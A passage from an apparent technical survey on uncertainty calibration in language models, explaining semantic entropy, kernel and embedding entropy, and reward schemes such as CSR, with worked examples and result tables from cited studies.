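| LUQ | 0.215 | 0.568 | 0.295 | 0.638 | 0.232 | 0.625 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.151 | 0.588 | 0.261 | 0.589 | 0.278 | 0.526 |
| GRPO | 0.082 | 0.631 | 0.111 | 0.687 | 0.051 | 0.630 |
| DPO | 0.054 | 0.621 | 0.061 | 0.674 | 0.040 | 0.626 |

Training with GRPO and DPO greatly improved calibration, but the trained models ranked sentences only slightly better than LUQ, and on PopQA the ranking was almost the same. Consistency between samples again ranks claims fairly well, and correctness labels mainly improve the scale of the scores. The trained model is about 20 times faster than LUQ because it needs no extra samples. Combining its scores with LUQ's raised the Spearman correlation by about five points, so the two signals are partly independent.

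Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, argue that GRPO is a poor way to train claim-level confidence. Each response contains different claims, so differences in reward may reflect the claims more than the quality of the confidences. They instead use DPO on pairs of responses that make identical claims and differ only where another model has corrected the confidences and the reasoning about them. However, GRPO did nearly as well as DPO in Zhang and colleagues' results, which suggests that it can still work despite this problem.

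They then train for accuracy in a separate stage that leaves the confidence tokens out of the update. Each correct claim adds 0.4 to the reward and each wrong one subtracts 0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being right. On biographies, claim accuracy rose from 45.7% for the untrained model to 65.9%, but calibration got worse, with the ECE rising from 0.124 to 0.189 and the AUROC falling from 0.691 to 0.676. Calibration improved on FactBench, a set of varied factual prompts, where the ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136 and the AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667.

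## Semantic entropy as a target

Semantic entropy is a single number for each question that measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings, regardless of wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it to predict which questions an unmodified model gets wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used it to detect confabulations, which the paper defines as wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Neither paper trained a model on it.

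The probability of a semantic cluster $c$ is the total probability of all the texts $s$ that express its meaning, given the question $x$. Semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of these totals:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)$$

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over the three texts is 0.94 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The first two texts mean the same thing, so the probabilities of the meanings are 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. If the second text were "Rome", all three texts would have different meanings and the semantic entropy would also be 0.94 nats.

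### How the clustering works

The definition assumes that someone has already sorted the texts by meaning. Both papers do this with a judge, a language model that decides whether one statement implies another:

1. The model answers the question $K$ times.
2. The first answer starts a cluster.
3. The judge compares each later answer with the first member of each existing cluster and decides whether each of the two implies the other.
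4. The answer joins the first cluster where both implications hold. If there is none, it starts a new cluster.

The judge receives the question along with the answers. Without the question, "Paris" would not imply "The capital of France is Paris", because the word alone makes no claim.

Two answers share a cluster only if each implies the other, so "Honolulu, Hawaii" and "Hawaii" end up in different clusters. Farquhar and colleagues report a case where this rule caused an error. Llama 2 was asked when a British television company launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The clustering treated these as different meanings, so the score wrongly marked the answer as a likely confabulation.

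Comparing an answer with only one member of each cluster saves work, but the result can depend on the order of the answers. Real judges make mistakes and tolerate small differences, so their decisions aren't always transitive, meaning that a judge may match X with Y and Y with Z but not X with Z. Suppose ten samples contain "1 October 1998" four times, "October 1998" twice and "1998" four times, and a lenient judge matches "October 1998" with each of the other two versions but doesn't match those two with each other. If "October 1998" comes first, all ten answers join its cluster and the entropy is 0. If "1 October 1998" comes first, the four "1998" answers form their own cluster and the entropy is 0.67. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say it was not noticeable in practice because most cases were clear.

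The judge also agreed with hand labels on about 93% of 300 examples from one dataset and 95% of 300 from another. At a sampling temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsensical, its accuracy was only 61%. Semantic entropy predicted errors best at a temperature of 0.5, which balanced variety against accuracy. But if a training target is meant to teach the model to describe how consistently it answers users, the samples should be drawn at the temperature it uses to answer them.

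### Counting samples or adding up probabilities

Semantic entropy has to be estimated from the samples because a model could write too many texts to list. Farquhar and colleagues' main version adds up the probabilities of the sampled texts in each cluster and divides by the total for all the clusters. Their "discrete" version counts samples instead, so a cluster with six of the ten answers has a probability of 0.6.

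For very short answers, adding up probabilities is more precise than counting. Suppose the model in Group 2 gives A with probability 0.75 and B with 0.25, and the six-to-four split arose by chance. Counting gives an entropy of 0.67. Once each letter has appeared, the two token probabilities give the true value, 0.56.

This advantage shrinks for longer answers, where ten samples cover only a few of the possible wordings and each extra token makes a text less probable. Farquhar and colleagues replace the probability of a text with the geometric mean of its token probabilities so that long answers don't count for too little. An answer whose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 then counts as 0.6 instead of 0.36. They admit that this substitution has little theoretical justification. Models that reason before answering pose another difficulty, because the probability of an answer after one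 piece of reasoning is not its overall probability.

Kuhn and colleagues used another estimator, which takes the equally weighted average of $-\log p(c \mid x)$ over the clusters. They describe it as unbiased, but the formula as printed gives rare meanings too much weight. For two clusters with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.20, but the actual entropy is 0.33.

Counting performed about as well as adding up probabilities in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, and it works with models that don't reveal their probabilities. But McCabe (2026), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that counting underestimates the true semantic entropy, as theory predicts. If a model has two possible answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.33, but the average estimate from ten samples is 0.27. The error is much larger when there are many possible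 meanings. A model that chooses evenly among 100 answers has an entropy of 4.61, but an estimate from ten samples can't exceed 2.30. A model trained on these labels will learn to understate its uncertainty, most of all on questions where it is guessing.

### What the score keeps and loses

Counting gives the five example groups these scores. The last two columns show the confidence obtained from each score by a common conversion and, for comparison, the share of the most common meaning.

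| Group | Shares of the meanings | Semantic entropy | exp(−entropy) | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.23 | 0.29 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The entropy over the three wordings in Group 1 is 1.09. Without clustering, a model that always answers "Paris" in one of these wordings would therefore look less certain than one that alternates between two different answers.

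Unlike the maximum answer frequency, semantic entropy also reflects how the minority answers split, so Group 3 scores higher than Group 2. This extra information helps predict errors, though sometimes only slightly. For a 30-billion-parameter OPT model, Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions, compared with 0.79 for counting the different meanings. On questions about a given passage, the figures were 0.77 and 0.66. Across 30 combinations of task and model, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.69 for entropy over texts and 0.70 for a version of P(True).

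Like any score for a whole question, semantic entropy doesn't depend on which answer the model gives, nor does it depend on how different the meanings are. An even split between "1912" and "1913" scores 0.69, and so would one between "1912" and "1650", although a reader would find the second disagreement far more alarming.

Stable errors such as Sydney score 0, and Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't address them. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, where many questions invite a common misconception. Wrong answers had a slightly higher average entropy than right ones, 0.115 against 0.060.

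Questions with several good answers cause the opposite error. If a model is asked to name any prime number below 208 and gives ten different primes in ten samples, its semantic entropy is 2.30, the highest possible for ten samples, although every answer is right. A model trained on this target would learn to express extreme doubt about those answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that current uncertainty estimators work well on unambiguous questions but do little better than chance on ambiguous ones. The training questions should therefore have a single correct answer, or the judge should treat all acceptable answers as equivalent.

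### Entropy is not a probability

An entropy such as 0.67 has to be converted to a probability before it can be used in a sentence such as "I am 60% sure". A common conversion is $\hat s = \exp(-SE)$, which is 1 when all the answers agree and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Its reciprocal, $\exp(SE)$, is the effective number of meanings, which is 2 for an even two-way split and 3.4 for Group 3. So $\hat s$ is the chance of randomly picking the right meaning from that many equally likely ones.

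That is usually lower than the probability a user wants. If the model had perfect semantic calibration, the most common answer would be right 60% of the time in cases like Group 2, but $\hat s$ is 0.51. In Group 3, $\hat s$ is 0.29 instead of 0.6. In fact, $\hat s$ can never exceed the largest share, $p_{\max}$. Every share is at most $p_{\max}$, so

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c \;\ge\; -\sum_c p_c \log p_{\max} = -\log p_{\max}$$

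and therefore $\exp(-SE) \le p_{\max}$. The two are equal only when all the clusters are the same size, as in Groups 1, 4 and 5. For a model that is overconfident in its repeated answers, a low figure may happen to be closer to its accuracy, but that would be a coincidence of two errors.

The other common conversion, one minus the scaled entropy, gives Group 2 a confidence of 0.71. That is too high, and it rises with the number of samples. The same 60/40 split gives 0.78 with 20 samples and 0.85 with 100.

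No other formula can recover the missing probability, because the entropy doesn't determine it. Suppose a model answers two questions eight times each. On the first, four answers agree and the other four are all different. On the second, the answers form four different pairs. Both groups have an entropy of $\log 4$, or about 1.39, but the most common answer's share is 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The most common answer also has a larger share in Group 3 than in Group 4, yet Group 3 has the higher entropy, so any conversion in which confidence falls as entropy rises will assign Group 3 the lower confidence.

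A correction fitted on labelled data can still calibrate the score over many questions, but it can't distinguish between two groups of questions with the same entropy.

Units are an easier problem, but they can cause errors. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report entropy in bits. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters gives the answers D, A, B, D and C in five samples, for an entropy of 1.92 bits, or 1.33 nats. The conversion gives 0.26 with the entropy in nats, but would incorrectly give 0.15 with the entropy in bits.

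### Do hard clusters break the training?

An answer either belongs to a cluster or it doesn't, so a small change in the samples can change the target abruptly. If 20 answers agree, the entropy is 0. If one differs in meaning from the other 19, the entropy divided by $\log 20$ rises to 0.07, whatever that answer is. Under the exponential conversion, that one answer lowers the confidence from 1 to 0.82, while the maximum answer frequency falls only to 0.95. Shi and colleagues, who compare semantic entropy with three other targets in training, warn that an all-or-nothing comparison may separate different answers too sharply.

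If the target is computed before training, such jumps don't make the reward discontinuous and so don't disrupt training in that way. Suppose the target for a question is an uncertainty $t$ and the model states an uncertainty $u$. The reward $-(u-t)^2$ changes smoothly with $u$ because $t$ is fixed throughout training. GRPO doesn't differentiate the reward anyway, and in supervised fine-tuning the target is part of the training text.

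The drawback of hard clusters is a modest loss in label quality. Ten samples can produce 39 different entropies but only ten values of the maximum answer frequency, so the entropy labels are less coarse. The two kinds of label are about equally noisy. For a model with two answers of probability 0.9 and 0.1, the scaled entropy and the frequency from ten samples both have a standard deviation of 0.09. Drawing more samples reduces the noise in both.

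Sampling more answers doesn't fix a systematic mistake by the judge, which can move a whole cluster at once, as with the date and the year. Two alternatives soften the boundaries between clusters. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) lets an answer belong partly to several clusters, depending on its similarity to each cluster's centre. Kernel language entropy replaces the clusters with graded similarities between answers. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this method gives the same result as semantic entropy when only answers in the same cluster count as similar.

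Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) make a stronger criticism in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, but of a different use of semantic entropy. Some training methods compute the semantic entropy of each group of responses and shrink the GRPO update when it is high, on the theory that scattered answers give an unreliable signal. Zhang and colleagues object that entropy doesn't distinguish a near miss from a completely wrong approach, and that it doesn't depend on the rewards. The model has the most to learn from a scattered group in which some answers are right and others wrong, but these methods make it learn less from such a group.

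The objection about distance applies equally when semantic entropy is used as a target for verbal uncertainty. The objection about rewards mostly does not apply, because high entropy in this case changes what the model should say about the question rather than how much the model learns from it.

Their own results are also weaker than the title suggests. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions about stories. Accuracy was 66.2% with plain GRPO, 71.8% when semantic entropy scaled the updates, and 73.8% with the better of their two replacements, which measure distance between meanings. Semantic entropy therefore achieved most of the improvement. On one set of mathematics problems, it also correlated slightly more strongly with the model's success rate than either replacement did (−0.733, against −0.728 and −0.660).

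### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, used semantic entropy to decide whether to train a model to answer a question or abstain. They sampled ten answers to each training question at a temperature of 1 and computed the entropy by counting how many answers shared each meaning. If the entropy was above a threshold, the training text was "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, it was the model's own answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.1. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 2,000 questions per dataset.

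With a threshold of 0.5, the model would learn to abstain in Groups 2, 3 and 4. With a threshold of 0.75, it would learn to abstain only in Group 3 and would still answer in Group 4, where it is choosing between two years at random.

To score the result, they measured how far a model is from answering every question correctly. If it gives $C$ right answers and $I$ wrong ones on $D$ questions, the accuracy-engagement distance is

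$$\text{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (D-C)^2}{2D^2}}$$

Lower scores are better. A model that answers everything and is right 70% of the time scores 0.30, and one that never answers scores 0.71. The table compares semantic entropy with two other ways of choosing which questions to abstain on. One uses entropy over the exact texts, and the other, R-Tuning, uses an answer key to choose the questions where the model's single answer was wrong. "New data" means the test questions came from a dataset outside the training set.

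| Basis for abstaining | Sentences | Short answers | Sentences, new data | Short answers, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.380 | 0.467 | 0.425 | 0.525 |
| Entropy over texts | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.485 |
| Wrong answers | 0.399 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.508 |
| Semantic entropy, small judge | 0.411 | 0.427 | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| Semantic entropy, large judge | 0.364 | 0.428 | 0.406 | 0.473 |

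For answers in full sentences, training on entropy over texts made the model much worse than no training, because the model rarely words a sentence the same way twice (the Group 1 problem). Training on semantic entropy also made the model worse on sentences when the judge was a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as judge, training on semantic entropy beat no training in all four settings, though only by about 0.02 on sentences.

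It is more surprising that training on semantic entropy worked better than training on labels from an answer key. Noise may be part of the explanation, since a single right-or-wrong label gives little information about one question and there were only 2,000 questions. The comparison also favours semantic entropy, because Tjandra and colleagues trained with nine thresholds and kept the one with the lowest AED on validation questions, while the method based on wrong answers had no threshold to tune. Computing the AED requires an answer key, so choosing the threshold required correct answers, although making the training labels did not.

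Abstaining also discards most of the information in the entropy. The model learns to give the same sentence whether the entropy is 0.8 or 2.3, and the user never sees an answer that might have been right.

### The gap between semantic and verbal uncertainty

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the doubt a model expresses follows its semantic entropy when it has not been trained to match them. They sampled several answers to each question and had another model rate how much doubt each expressed. Averaged over three sets of factual questions, the correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy was about 0.3 for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 0.60 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

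These correlations may make the models' wording look worse than it is, because semantic entropy handles refusals badly. If a model says "I don't know" in all ten samples, every answer has the same meaning and the entropy is 0, so a model that is consistently unsure appears certain. The correlation for the 8-billion-parameter Llama was 0.05 on PopQA, where it refused 43% of the questions, and 0.59 on TriviaQA, where it refused 5%. Anyone who uses semantic entropy as a training target has to remove refusals first or assign them high uncertainty by hand. Otherwise the model would learn to state full confidence when it refuses.

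Ji and colleagues then adjusted the wording without any fine-tuning. They compared the model's internal activations on questions that it answered with doubt and on questions that it answered assertively. The difference between the two averages is a direction $r$ in the space of activations, and adding more of it makes the model's answers sound less certain. When a detector flagged a likely error, they added $\alpha r$ to the activations, where

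$$\alpha = \text{clip}(\text{scaled semantic entropy} - \text{verbal uncertainty},\ 0,\ \alpha_{\max})$$

The semantic entropy therefore acts as a target while the model answers. The push grows with the amount of doubt missing from the words, and it is zero if they already express enough. These are the averages over the three datasets:

| Model | Correlation: before | after | Confident wrong answers: before | after | Refusals: before | after |
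|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.55 | 32.4% | 22.3% | 19.1% | 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.60 | 46.9% | 29.1% | 7.8% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.39 | 48.1% | 34.6% | 16.2% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 | 0.76 | 29.7% | 23.5% | 6.1% | 10.1% |

Confident errors fell for every model, and the share of correct answers fell by only 0.8 to 2.1 points. Ji and colleagues wanted graded hedges rather than refusals, but the smaller Llama changed mostly by refusing more often. Its refusals rose by almost nine points, while hedged wrong answers made up only 3.4% of its responses.

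A control experiment with random directions gave mixed results. On Natural Questions, pushing along a random direction reduced the smaller Llama's confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the uncertainty direction reduced them to 26.2%. On TriviaQA, the random direction reduced them nearly as much as the uncertainty direction did, from 23.3% to 20.1% compared with 19.0%.

The study also offers some evidence that a model could learn to state its semantic entropy in a single response, because some of the information that the samples provide is already present in the model before it answers. Ji and colleagues trained simple linear predictors to estimate both kinds of uncertainty from the model's internal state at the end of the question. On TriviaQA, an error detector that used these predictors had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.80 for one that used the sampled values. On PopQA, the figures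 were 0.75 and 0.76.

### Changing the answers instead of the words

All the methods so far leave the spread of the model's answers unchanged and adjust what the model says about it. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) change the spread itself in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. Calibration with semantic reward (CSR) trains a model to repeat its right answers and vary its wrong ones, so that agreement among its answers becomes a better sign of correctness.

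For each response $j$ in a GRPO group, let $Q_j$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat p_j$ be the share of the other responses that agree with it. The reward is

$$r_j = Q_j + \lambda\left[Q_j\,\hat p_j + (1-Q_j)(1-\hat p_j)\right]$$

where $\lambda$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Suppose A is right in Group 2 and $\lambda = 1$. Each "A" agrees with five of the other nine answers and earns 1.56, while each "B" agrees with three of them and earns 0.67. In Group 3, the four wrong answers all differ, so each earns 1.00.

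Without the term $Q_j$, a model could earn a high reward by giving a different wrong answer every time. When Yu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 without this term, its accuracy fell from 19% to about 3%.

Late in training, once $\lambda$ is above 1, an answer that no other response shares earns $\lambda$ if it is wrong but only 1 if it is right. At $\lambda = 1.2$ and with the eight responses per question that Yu and colleagues used, a right answer earns more than an unshared wrong one only if at least three of the eight responses are right. This may discourage the model from learning the hardest questions.

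CSR can't correct an error as stable as the one in Group 5 either. All ten responses give the same wrong answer, so each gets a reward of 0, and GRPO provides no training signal when all the rewards are equal. If even one response were "Canberra", it would get a reward of 1 and the other nine about 0.1 each, which would make the model more likely to give the right answer.

Yu and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on that dataset and three others. They computed CSR's confidence as $\exp(-SE)$ from 16 samples and compared CSR with two methods that train the model to state its confidence as a number. Rewarding Doubt uses a logarithmic scoring rule, and RLCR uses the Brier score. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

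| Method | Llama: ECE | AUROC | Qwen: ECE | AUROC | Mistral: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.173 | 0.747 | 0.259 | 0.788 | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.186 | 0.767 | 0.258 | 0.782 | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197 | 0.777 | 0.122 | 0.760 | 0.133 | 0.802 |
| RLCR | 0.163 | 0.702 | 0.199 | 0.703 | 0.184 | 0.675 |
| CSR | 0.108 | 0.834 | 0.111 | 0.868 | 0.130 | 0.805 |

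CSR has the best averages for all three models, although Rewarding Doubt nearly matches it on Mistral. The first two rows also use $\exp(-SE)$ from 16 samples, so the improvement over them comes from the training. The improvement remains with other formulas for computing confidence from the same samples, which suggests that the model's answers changed in the intended way. Average accuracy stayed within two points of the accuracy from training on correctness alone.

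The comparison with the stated numbers is less fair. For CSR, a question counts as correct in the AUROC if at least half of the 16 answers are right, whereas the verbal methods are scored on a single answer. At least half of the samples can be right only if they largely agree, so widely scattered answers always count as a failure. This makes the outcome easier to predict from agreement, which may explain some of CSR's lead in AUROC over the verbal methods.

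CSR's 16 samples use relatively few tokens because the answers are short. For Qwen, CSR used about 200 tokens per question in total, while a single RLCR response, with its reasoning and analysis, took about 640. Sorting the answers by meaning takes more computation than generating them, with up to 120 comparisons per question, though a simple measure of shared words can replace the judge with little effect on calibration.

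Even so, a CSR model doesn't state its confidence, so a user can't learn it from one response. Someone has to sample the model repeatedly and compute the entropy for each question. In principle, a developer could train the model a second time to state that entropy in words, and the target would be a better guide to correctness than one taken from an ordinary model. Yu and colleagues didn't try this. They argue against stated confidence altogether, partly because their RLCR-trained Llama stated different confidences in responses that gave the same answer.

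## Embedding entropy as a target

Embedding entropy measures how much a group of sampled answers varies in meaning. A separate embedding model turns each answer into a vector of several hundred numbers, with similar texts close together, and the target is the spread of these vectors. It therefore reflects degrees of similarity and requires no boundaries between meanings. Semantic entropy sorts answers into clusters and doesn't account for how far apart the clusters are.

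### How the calculation works

1. The model answers the question $K$ times, and the embedding model turns each answer into a vector $e_i$.
2. A kernel, which is a function that measures the similarity of two items, compares every pair of vectors. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\gamma\lVert e_i-e_j\rVert^2)$. It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster if $\gamma$ is large.
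3. The similarities fill a $K$ by $K$ matrix. Dividing it by its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, gives a new matrix $\rho$. Every answer has similarity 1 with itself, so the trace is simply $K$.
4. The matrix $\rho$ has $K$ eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its own special directions. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so they behave like a set of probabilities.
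5. The Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues is the von Neumann entropy of the matrix:

$$H(\rho) = -\text{tr}(\rho\log\rho) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$$

Dividing by $\log K$ puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1, as before. If all the answers are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the entropy is 0. If no answer resembles any other, every eigenvalue is $1/K$ and the scaled entropy is 1. The formula comes from quantum mechanics, where it measures how mixed a system's state is.

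A table of similarities can serve as a kernel here only if its matrix has no negative eigenvalues, because the entropy calculation treats the eigenvalues as probabilities. For example, the lenient judge that matched dates inconsistently would give the three pairs of dates similarities of 1, 1 and 0, and the resulting matrix has an eigenvalue of $1-\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.41. The RBF kernel never produces negative eigenvalues.

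### Similarity in the example groups

Group 4 splits evenly between "1912" and "1913". If identical answers have similarity 1 and the two years have similarity $s$, the only eigenvalues that can be nonzero are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$.

| Similarity between the years | Eigenvalues | Scaled entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.09 |

If the embeddings of the two years have a similarity of 0, the uncertainty score is the same as with clustering. A similarity of 0.2 hardly changes the score, but 0.9 reduces it by more than two-thirds, even though the model is still choosing between the two years at random. The score is most sensitive to changes in similarity when similarity is already high, and at 0.99 it would be only 0.01.

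Similarity between the options also lowers the scores of the other divided groups. At a similarity of 0.9, Group 2 falls from 0.29 to 0.08 and Group 3 from 0.53 to 0.13. Group 5 scores 0 at any similarity because all ten answers are "Sydney".

In an extreme case, four samples name four different options, but every pair has a similarity of 0.9. One eigenvalue is 0.925 and the other three are 0.025 each, so the scaled entropy is 0.25. Semantic entropy would be 1, the maximum. A model trained on the embedding score would learn to state an uncertainty of 25% on a question where no two of its answers agree.

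Whether a low score is a mistake depends on what the answers mean. In Farquhar and colleagues' example, clustering wrongly separated "1998" from "1 October 1998". If the samples split evenly between the two dates and their similarity is 0.9, embedding entropy lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.09, which is an improvement. With the same split and similarity, "1912" and "1913" also score 0.09, even though they contradict each other. Embedding entropy captures degrees of difference in meaning, but it understates contradictions between answers that are worded almost alike.

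### Kernel Language Entropy

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of replacing clusters with a kernel in *Kernel Language Entropy*. They prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure by turning any clustering into a matrix in which each cluster $c$ has a square block on the diagonal and all other entries are 0. If the cluster has probability $p(c)$ and contains $m$ answers, every entry in its block is $p(c)/m$. The block's only non-zero eigenvalue is $p(c)$, so the von Neumann entropy of the whole matrix equals the semantic entropy. In Group 4, each year has a five-by-five block filled with 0.1, whose non-zero eigenvalue is 0.5.

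Compared with that special case, similarity between clusters can only lower the score, and wording differences within a cluster can only raise it. An embedding model usually produces both effects.

The kernel that Nikitin and colleagues tested doesn't use embeddings, however. It starts from an entailment judge like the one used for clustering. For each pair of answers and in each direction, the judge decides whether one answer implies the other (weight 1), contradicts it (weight 0) or does neither (weight 0.5). The two weights add up to a link of between 0 and 2. If $W$ is the matrix of links and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the heat kernel is

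$$\exp\left(-t(D-W)\right)$$

The kernel describes how heat placed on one answer would spread along the links to the others in time $t$, and its eigenvalues are always positive. The researchers' default for $t$ is 0.3. With that value and a judge that makes no mistakes, the scaled entropy is 0.60 for Group 4 and 0.13 for an even split between "1998" and "1 October 1998". The kernel handles both cases sensibly because contradictory answers have no link between them, however similar their wording. But the scale has changed. Semantic entropy is 0.30 for Group 4, and ten identical answers now score 0.07 instead of 0.

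Nikitin and colleagues compared this measure with semantic entropy on 60 combinations of model and dataset, with ten full-sentence answers per question. Its advantage was clear for instruction-tuned models and marginal for the others. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the AUROC for predicting errors rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.87 on biomedical questions. For Falcon 40B, it rose by only 0.01 on TriviaQA and fell by 0.02 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

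These results are evidence for graded entailment and may not carry over to embeddings, which Nikitin and colleagues left for future work. Shi and colleagues use the name "Kernel Language Entropy" for a version with an RBF kernel on embeddings, so the two methods are easy to confuse.

### The kernel width sets the scale

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) scale every embedding to length 1, apply an RBF kernel and compute the von Neumann entropy. They call this a spectral measure because it comes from the eigenvalues. They usually set $\gamma = 1$, but used 100 on one dataset.

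That dataset, AmbigInst, contains ambiguous instructions, many of which are to sort a list of objects. Sorting alphabetically gives "Apple, Book, Pen", and sorting by word length gives "Pen, Book, Apple". These answers are different, but their embeddings are close together. About 60% of the pairs of answers in AmbigInst were less than 0.4 apart, whereas in AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the corresponding distance was about 1.0.

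The scaled entropy depends heavily on $\gamma$ at such distances. Suppose ten samples give ten different answers, all 0.4 apart. With $\gamma = 1$, every pair has a similarity of 0.85 and the scaled entropy is 0.30, the same as for an even split between two completely unrelated answers. With $\gamma = 100$, the similarities are practically 0 and the scaled entropy is 1. The model's behaviour is identical in both cases, so a raw embedding entropy of 0.3 cannot be interpreted without knowing the embedding model and the kernel width.

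A narrower kernel separates "1912" from "1913", but it also separates different wordings of the same answer. The following table uses invented distances of 0.6 between the three wordings of "Paris" in Group 1 and 0.3 between the two years in Group 4. In practice, a short answer and a full sentence with the same meaning could easily be further apart than two different years.

| | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 10$ | $\gamma = 100$ | Scaled semantic entropy |
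|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (same meaning) | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Group 4 (incompatible years) | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Group 1 looks more uncertain than Group 4 at every value of $\gamma$, because the RBF kernel always assigns a lower similarity to the pair that is further apart. As $\gamma$ grows, the measure approaches entropy over exact texts. Tjandra and colleagues trained models on that entropy, and the models became worse at answering in full sentences. As $\gamma$ shrinks towards 0, every group's score approaches 0. Instructing the model to answer in a fixed short format would remove most of the variation in Group 1, but it wouldn't move the embeddings of the two years further apart.

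### How well embeddings represent numbers

The problem is likely to be common with numerical answers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each paired with two answers that differ only in a number. For a question about which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200, for example, one answer gives 220 and the other 180. The right answer's embedding should lie closer to the question's.

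The embedding models' accuracy averaged 54%, when guessing would achieve 50%. Models built from large language models did somewhat better than older types, at 56% against 51%. Accuracy also varied with the format of the number, averaging 62% for numbers such as 0.5 and 0.8 but only 50% for four-digit whole numbers, the format of the years in Group 4.

The results suggest that distances between embeddings are a poor guide to numerical differences, so there is little reason to expect "1650" to lie reliably further from "1912" than "1913" does. They don't establish that "1912" and "1913" have a similarity of 0.9, because this test is harder than telling two numbers apart. An embedding model could place 220 and 180 far apart and still fail to place the right one nearer the question.

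Similar usage can even be a sign that two answers are incompatible. In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) use this idea to flag doubtful claims while a model writes. If the model has written "$1," and the likely next tokens are "699" and "499", the two continuations contradict each other because either could fill the same place. Uncertainty between "an" and "the" doesn't matter in the same way. They count which tokens most often stand next to each candidate in Wikipedia and treat a large overlap between the neighbours as a contradiction. They then compute the von Neumann entropy of a heat kernel that combines these contradictions with the candidates' probabilities.

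When Dentan and colleagues looked only at the most suspicious claims, covering up to a fifth of all errors, an average of 78% were wrong. The best existing method, which uses an entailment judge, reached 69% but was still slightly better overall. The study did not train a model to state the resulting score, but it illustrates that whether von Neumann entropy blurs answers depends on the similarities that go into the matrix.

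### Ambiguous questions

Walha and colleagues designed their measure to separate two sources of disagreement. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question, which may have several reasonable interpretations, and epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. Another model, GPT-4o, writes up to ten clarified versions $W$ of the question, and the model under test answers each one ten times. The entropy of all the answers $Y$ together then splits into two parts:

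$$H(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_W\left[H(Y\mid W)\right]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_W\left[H(Y\mid W)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

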